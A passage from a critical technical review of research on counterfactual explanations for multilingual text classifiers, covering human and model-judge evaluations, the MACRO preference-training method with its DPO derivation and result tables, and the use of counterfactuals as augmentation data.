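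The three raters who preferred iFlip's news counterfactuals also scored them for completeness and feasibility. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, report an average of 5.1 out of 6 for completeness, compared with 3.3 for a single prompt, and 4.8 for feasibility, compared with 3.4. The weaker methods often changed only some of the mentions of a person or organisation, or produced unnatural text. Readers can judge these defects well, but "completeness" meant whether the counterfactual sufficiently explained the model's decision, which nobody can judge just by reading it. "Feasibility" meant whether it offered practical actions, which doesn't suit a task about the topic of a news article. The raters also weren't typical users, since one was a co-author of *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*.

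In a larger study, on quantization, Wang and colleagues had 48 native English speakers rate counterfactuals for trustworthiness and coherence. Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters wrote the counterfactuals for natural language inference. Those from compressed models scored only 1.3% lower than those from the full models. The raters agreed reasonably well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

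Language models can't yet replace such raters. In the quantization study, model judges mostly agreed with one another, but their scores correlated weakly or even negatively with people's scores, and the mismatch was worse for counterfactuals than for explanations in words. In the iFlip study, model judges preferred the same method as the human raters, which may be because the defects were more obvious. A model can probably recognise a half-edited news article, but not a difference of 1.3%. Neither study tested judges in a language such as Swahili, where the models are weaker.

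The 90 people in *Truth or Twist?* only chose labels for edited texts, so their answers can show whether an edit changed the meaning but not whether they learned anything about a classifier from it. Kalyvas and colleagues compared edits with passages that people had marked as evidence, and they acknowledge that their measures may not capture whether an explanation is understandable or useful.

Asking readers to predict what the model will do is more informative. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether people and language models could predict a model's answers better after reading its explanations. Those explanations were in words, and the counterfactuals served as the new questions whose answers were to be predicted. The same test would work for counterfactual explanations. Researchers could show readers the edited sentence about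 Vidal, then ask how mBERT would label "Vidal joined Barcelona three years ago". If the edit explains anything, readers who have seen it should guess correctly more often than readers who haven't.

*Parallel Universes* and *MACRO* have no such results, but a test with language models as readers gives reason for caution. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models tried to predict how two Qwen models would respond to changed inputs. The Qwen models' own explanations didn't improve the readers' predictions. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones with confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the answer.

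## Training experiments: rewarding better counterfactuals and reusing them as data

Language models that are only prompted often copy the input, answer in the wrong language or rewrite too much. In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues tried to correct these faults by training models with a reward for edits that were small and changed the label. The trained models changed their own labels somewhat more often, and their edits stayed slightly closer in meaning to the originals. However, picking the best of several attempts by a model without this training might work better.

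### Scoring ten attempts at the same edit

For each training text, the model writes ten counterfactuals with the usual direct prompt. The researchers make its word choices more random than normal so that the counterfactuals differ. They then remove duplicates and give each remaining counterfactual three scores.

In the formulas, y is the model's label for the original text x, and g is the target label. The logit z_c(x) is the model's raw score for label c on text x. The function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

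flip score = 1 if M(x′) = g, otherwise 0

margin score = σ( z_g(x′) − z_y(x′) ) if M(x′) = g, otherwise σ( z_y(x) − z_y(x′) )

edit score = 1 − d(x, x′) / |x|

For a successful edit, the margin score measures how strongly the classifier favors the target label over the original one. For a failed edit, it measures how much support the original label lost, so a near miss scores higher than an edit that had no effect. The total is a weighted sum in which the flip and edit scores always have a weight of 1, and the margin score has a weight from 0.5 to 2, depending on the model and dataset.

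Suppose the model has to move "The athlete set a new record in the marathon" from sports to health. The table shows four invented attempts, with distances counted in words and all weights set to 1:

| Attempt | Flip | Margin | Edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient showed improvement in the rehabilitation | 1 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| The patient set a new record in the marathon | 0 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.62 |
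| The patient set a new record in the clinic | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 2.40 |
| Doctors advise every parent to have their children vaccinated against measles | 1 | 0.99 | −0.22 | 1.77 |

The sentence about the clinic ranks first because it reaches the target label with only two changed words. The sentence about the patient in the marathon ranks last. The two form a training pair, with the clinic sentence as the preferred answer and the marathon sentence as the rejected one.

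An unchanged copy would score 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is more than some successful but very long rewrites. The researchers therefore always use a copy as the rejected answer if the model produced one. They discard a text if none of the model's ten attempts changes the label, which happened with only 8% of the texts.

### Training on pairs

The training method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Before that, developers usually trained a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well. The aim was to maximise

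average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how strongly the second term holds the model back. Write π(c | q) for the probability that the model gives answer c to prompt q, and π_ref for the same probability in a frozen copy of the starting model. The best possible model for a reward r then has a known form:

π(c | q) = π_ref(c | q) × exp( r(q, c) / β ) / Z(q)

Solving for the reward gives

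r(q, c) = β × log( π(c | q) / π_ref(c | q) ) + β × log Z(q)

Z(q) is a sum over all possible answers, which is far too expensive to compute. But in the standard model of preferences, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(q) cancels out. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs, without a reward model. For a preferred answer c⁺ and a rejected answer c⁻, the quantity to minimise is

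loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(c⁺ | q) / π_ref(c⁺ | q) ) − log( π(c⁻ | q) / π_ref(c⁻ | q) ) ] )

Wang and colleagues set β to 0.2. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the clinic sentence and halves that of the marathon sentence, the loss falls to 0.56.

It falls by the same amount if the clinic sentence becomes half as likely and the marathon sentence an eighth as likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls such a drop in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. The drop is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but the probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning. In the experiments of *DPO-Shift* (2025), both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely on average.

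The two sentences in the example counterfactual pair share their first eight words, so the probabilities of those words cancel out in the formula. The pair therefore teaches the model to write "clinic" instead of "marathon" after those words, but nothing about replacing "athlete" with "patient".

It isn't clear whether such close pairs are good training material. *DCRM* (2025) rates pairs higher when they differ greatly in reward but little otherwise, which favours close pairs. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that direct preference optimization can make overly strong updates on pairs that differ by only a few edits. In *MACRO*, however, the average total score of Qwen3-4B's counterfactuals rose by about 9% after training, mostly because there were fewer poor ones.

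### Results in seven languages

Wang and colleagues trained each of their four models on 600 SIB200 sentences per language and, separately, on 800 TAXI1500 verses per language. Each training run took between 23 and 73 minutes on one processor. They compared the trained models with direct prompting and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred answers without showing it the rejected ones. The averages over the seven languages were:

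| Model | Dataset | Any-flip rate: prompt (%) | Any-flip rate: fine-tuning (%) | Any-flip rate: MACRO (%) | Similarity: prompt | Similarity: fine-tuning | Similarity: MACRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | SIB200 | 62 | 71 | 68 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | SIB200 | 61 | 67 | 63 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | SIB200 | 61 | 71 | 70 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Gemma3-12B | SIB200 | 81 | 83 | 85 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
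| Gemma3-4B | TAXI1500 | 53 | 56 | 60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | TAXI1500 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | TAXI1500 | 50 | 62 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma3-12B | TAXI1500 | 75 | 71 | 79 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The researchers report that MACRO improved validity by 12.55% and minimality by 3.13% over direct prompting. These are relative gains, and in absolute terms the any-flip rate rose from about 63% to 69%. The 12.55% appears to be an average of 56 percentage gains, one for each combination of model, dataset and language. About a fifth of it comes from Qwen3-8B on the Swahili verses, where the rate rose from 11% to 27%.

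The improvement is small but consistent. The any-flip rate rose in 53 of the 56 cases, and the average target-flip rate rose from 49% to 54%. The extra flips therefore seem unlike those from translation, which mostly missed the target.

The evidence on minimality is weaker. The 3.13% refers to embedding similarity, while the average normalised edit distance rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52. This rise comes from Chinese, where edit distance rose for every model on both datasets. Across the other six languages combined, edit distance barely changed.

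According to Wang and colleagues, MACRO largely mitigates the trade-off between validity and minimality that Mayne and colleagues found. It does seem to balance the two better, but the smallest edit that would have worked is unknown in these experiments, so the trained models' edits may still be much larger than necessary.

Preference optimisation's advantage over supervised fine-tuning is less consistent than the researchers suggest when they call it essential. On TAXI1500, it gave higher flip rates and higher similarity for all four models. On SIB200, fine-tuning flipped more labels for three of the four models, though with larger edits. The rejected answers help most clearly by preventing copies. MACRO cut copying by 58.21% relative to direct prompting, while fine-tuning cut it by 19.64%. MACRO also cut wrong-language output by 49.65%.

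The researchers do not compare the trained models with simply keeping the best of ten attempts. They generate and score ten attempts per text to build the training pairs, and at least one attempt changed the label for 91.8% of the training texts. The trained models, with one attempt per text, changed the label for 69% of the test texts. Keeping the best of ten would take ten times as much computing per explanation but would need no training.

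### Swahili after training

Training did little for the Qwen models in Swahili. On SIB200, Qwen3-4B's any-flip rate fell from 49% to 41%, and its target-flip rate rose only from 13% to 14%. Qwen3-8B's target-flip rate rose from 24% to 26% on the Swahili sentences and from 1% to 8% on the verses. The Gemma models did not have this problem, and Gemma3-12B reached the target for 75% of the Swahili sentences after training.

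The selection of training texts may be part of the reason. A text stays in the training set if any attempt changes the label, even if none reaches the target. If each of Qwen3-4B's attempts had a 13% chance of reaching the target, about a quarter of the Swahili texts would have no successful attempt, but the researchers kept 97% of all Swahili texts. For many of these texts, the preferred answer was probably the best of several attempts that all missed the target.

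Copying the input less often also doesn't necessarily make the explanations better. Given the verse about the servant of the Lord, Qwen3-8B returned the Swahili text unchanged before training. After training, it replaced the word for "good" with the noun for "changes" and wrote that the servant should be able to "add a mistake, again a mistake". This counts as an improvement because the label changed from grace to faith. Training worked as intended on the English version of the verse, where the model changed "gentle" to "cruel" and "showing restraint" to "showing no restraint", and the label changed from grace to violence.

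For the sentence about the early detection of cancer, Qwen3-8B reached the target label, travel, in four of the seven languages with direct prompting but in only two after training. In its English edit after training, tourists were promised the "early discovery of destinations, tuberculosis, HIV and malaria".

The training carried over to other languages. Wang and colleagues tested the two smaller models in Bulgarian, Greek, Spanish, Hindi, Thai and Turkish, none of which they had used in training. The any-flip rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons, but the effect on similarity was mixed.

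### Removing one score at a time

Among the invented attempts at the marathon sentence, the failed edit with one changed word would rank first without the flip score, and the new sentence about measles would rank first without the edit score.

The same thing happened in the real experiments. The researchers retrained Qwen3-8B with one score missing each time. For English SIB200 sentences, the results were:

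| Scores used | Any-flip rate (%) | Target-flip rate (%) | Similarity | Edit distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 73.7 | 55.6 | 0.663 | 0.308 | 37.9 |
| No flip score | 52.5 | 38.4 | 0.705 | 0.261 | 36.0 |
| No margin score | 62.6 | 45.5 | 0.702 | 0.263 | 35.0 |
| No edit score | 92.9 | 81.8 | 0.348 | 0.665 | 28.9 |

Without the edit score, the model scores much better on three of the five measures. It flips more labels, reaches the target far more often and writes more predictable text, but it does this by replacing the original. For example, its counterfactual for the verse about the servant begins "Being cruel and unkind to others is a sin" and keeps almost nothing of the verse.

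The target-flip rate revealed many of the accidental flips in translated counterfactuals, but it can't reveal this problem, because a model can reach any label by writing a new text about the requested topic.

Without the flip score, the model tended to make incomplete edits. For example, it turned a sentence about running into one about "the change from the policy to the legislative mile run", which it classified as science/technology instead of politics.

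The margin score is the only one that requires the model's logits, which many commercial models don't provide. Without this score, Gemma3-4B did no better on SIB200 than with direct prompting (62%), and Qwen3-8B gained two points instead of nine. On TAXI1500, Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain. The researchers say the version without the margin score can explain black-box models, but it still involves training the model, so it requires either the weights or a provider that allows fine-tuning.

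### Why the researchers dropped the reward for agreeing with English

Wang and colleagues also tried a fourth score, which rewarded a counterfactual for agreeing with the English one. They took the idea from *MAPO* (2024), which uses it to bring a model's reasoning in other languages closer to its reasoning in English. A translation model called NLLB-200 receives, say, the Swahili counterfactual and calculates how likely it would be to translate it into the English counterfactual:

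agreement score = σ( average log-probability of each English word piece, given the Swahili text )

In a small test with Qwen3-8B, this lowered the any-flip rate in eight of 14 combinations of language and dataset and raised it in five. The largest drop, from 74% to 57%, was on English SIB200 sentences, which is odd because English was the reference. The researchers also report noticeably larger edits, but similarity fell by at most 0.035 and didn't fall at all for most languages on TAXI1500.

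They dropped the score mainly because English isn't always the best language for counterfactuals. Choosing a better reference would require first testing every language for each model and task.

A more basic problem is that rewarding agreement could make the Swahili explanation less faithful if the model relies on different words in each language. The same risk doesn't arise in mathematics, where correct solutions to a problem should agree in any language. The score also depends on how well NLLB-200 handles Swahili, and most of it reflects words that neither edit changed.

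### Training may change the model being explained

Each model in *MACRO* explains its own labels, so training it to write better counterfactuals may also change how it classifies. If a model removed a post before this training, an explanation written afterward would come from the retrained model, which might label the post differently.

To check whether training had damaged classification, the researchers measured accuracy on the original test texts. It hardly changed for the Gemma models and rose slightly for the Qwen models, with the largest gains on TAXI1500, where Qwen3-8B went from 28.9% to 31.6%. They conclude that training preserved the decision boundary. They also tested the two smaller models on MMLU and MMLU-ProX, two large collections of exam-style questions, where general ability stayed about the same or improved slightly.

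As with the translated XNLI pairs, accuracy can stay similar while many labels change. Qwen3-4B classified 77.5% of the SIB200 sentences correctly before training and 77.9% afterwards. If it made its mistakes on entirely different sentences, almost 45% of its labels would have changed. The real number is probably much lower, and comparing the two sets of labels would show what it is. Running the untrained model on the new counterfactuals would be just as easy, and would show how many change its label too.

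Whether the change matters depends on which model people use. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes a classifier on purpose, so that the counterfactuals for its decisions are plausible and suggest changes a person could make. That is reasonable if developers deploy the retrained classifier. For explaining a model already in use, training a separate explainer is safer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for reward models. It tests proposed explanations by changing the answers and observing the target model's scores, then trains the explainer on the results with direct preference optimisation. With MACRO, one could similarly use the trained copy only to write counterfactuals and leave the labelling to the original model.

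Better flip rates also don't prove that a model has learned to predict its own behaviour. It may have learned a general strategy, such as replacing more of the topic words, that would flip any classifier's label. Researchers could test whether the trained model's edits improve more at flipping its own labels than at flipping those of an unrelated model. *Would this change your answer?* trained models more directly, by asking them whether a specific change to the input would alter their answer. But a much more capable model produced the training data, so the researchers warn that any improvement may have come from imitating it. That explanation doesn't apply to *MACRO*, where each model learns only from its own attempts.

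### Training classifiers on counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also serve as extra training examples for a classifier, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Researchers hope that pairs of similar texts with different labels will teach the classifier which words matter.

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* tested this by training new copies of mBERT on original texts, with or without counterfactuals from the three generators. With originals and direct counterfactuals in all six languages, accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

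| Language | XNLI: Qwen2.5-7B | XNLI: Gemma3-27B | XNLI: Llama3.3-70B | SIB200: Qwen2.5-7B | SIB200: Gemma3-27B | SIB200: Llama3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.2 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Arabic | +1.7 | +1.9 | +1.6 | −1.0 | −5.1 | +2.0 |
| German | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | +1.2 | +2.3 | +2.6 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Hindi | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 | −5.1 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
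| Swahili | −1.3 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −8.1 | −5.1 |

On XNLI, the counterfactuals helped in most languages but hurt in Swahili. The SIB200 results are much less certain because the scores are consistent with a test set of only 99 sentences, where each sentence changes the score by about one point. Swahili is again the exception, with lower scores for all three generators.

The researchers emphasise that multilingual augmentation works better than English-only augmentation. Most of that difference comes from the original texts. Adding originals in the other five languages raised Swahili accuracy on XNLI from 49% to 59% without any counterfactuals. The counterfactuals also worked better in the multilingual setting. When mBERT was trained only on English texts and English counterfactuals, accuracy in the other languages fell in 13 of 15 cases on XNLI.

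Translated counterfactuals were less useful as training data than direct ones. On XNLI, direct counterfactuals raised accuracy in 14 of 18 combinations of generator and language, while translated ones lowered it in 14 of 18. In Swahili, however, translated counterfactuals from Gemma and Llama lowered accuracy by less than one point, while direct ones lowered it by more than three.

The gains on XNLI may have causes other than the edits. Adding counterfactuals doubles the number of training examples, and the runs with Qwen's and Llama's counterfactuals also used different training settings from the baseline. Gemma's counterfactuals brought similar gains with the baseline's settings, so the settings can't be the whole explanation. A baseline trained with an equal number of additional original texts would show how much the edits contributed.

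The researchers also tested these classifiers on counterfactuals written by people and translated by Llama. With multilingual training on SIB200 and direct counterfactuals, accuracy rose in 12 of 18 cases and fell in three, all in Swahili. But judging by the scores, the test probably used only about 50 texts per language. The XNLI results show little because even the baseline was only 30% to 40% accurate, and guessing would be right about a third of the time.

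### How counterfactuals create label noise

Suppose a classifier changes its label for the marathon sentence from sports to health when the generator turns "the marathon" into "the hospital marathon". The edit is useful as an explanation because it shows that the classifier relies too much on the word "hospital". But the edited sentence is still about sports, so adding it to the training data with the label "health" teaches the next classifier the same mistake.

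Wrong labels in training data are called label noise. If 700 counterfactuals, 40% of them with the wrong label, are added to 700 correctly labeled original texts, 20% of the training labels are wrong. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* gives label noise as a reason for the disappointing results on SIB200, where edits often changed mBERT's label but not the topic. The generator supplied the labels for the counterfactuals, so its mistakes went into the training data too.

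Removing obviously bad examples (copies and output in the wrong language) seems to help a little. In a small test on XNLI with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose by 0.2 points in English, 0.4 in Arabic, 0.7 in German and 1.2 in Spanish after this filtering.

They also report gains of more than two points in Hindi and Swahili, but those figures are unreliable. The accuracies they give for the unfiltered data, 75.76% and 76.77%, are from SIB200, while the XNLI accuracies were 62.32% and 57.74%. It is therefore unclear whether filtering helps in the language that lost the most.

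In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues used counterfactuals to train Gemma3-12B, a much larger model than mBERT. Fine-tuning on the original texts alone gave 92.5% accuracy on SIB200 and 76.9% on TAXI1500. Adding counterfactuals from the MACRO-trained model raised accuracy to 93.1% and 77.2%, while adding counterfactuals from direct prompting lowered it to 91.8% and 75.2%.

MACRO gains nine correct answers out of 1,428 on SIB200 and three out of 777 on TAXI1500. In Swahili, it gains five on SIB200 and loses one on TAXI1500. Another training run could easily reverse differences this small.

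The researchers added a counterfactual to the training data only if the model itself gave it the target label. This removes failed edits, but it can't remove a text about a hospital marathon mislabeled "health", because a model that relies on the word "hospital" would give it that label.
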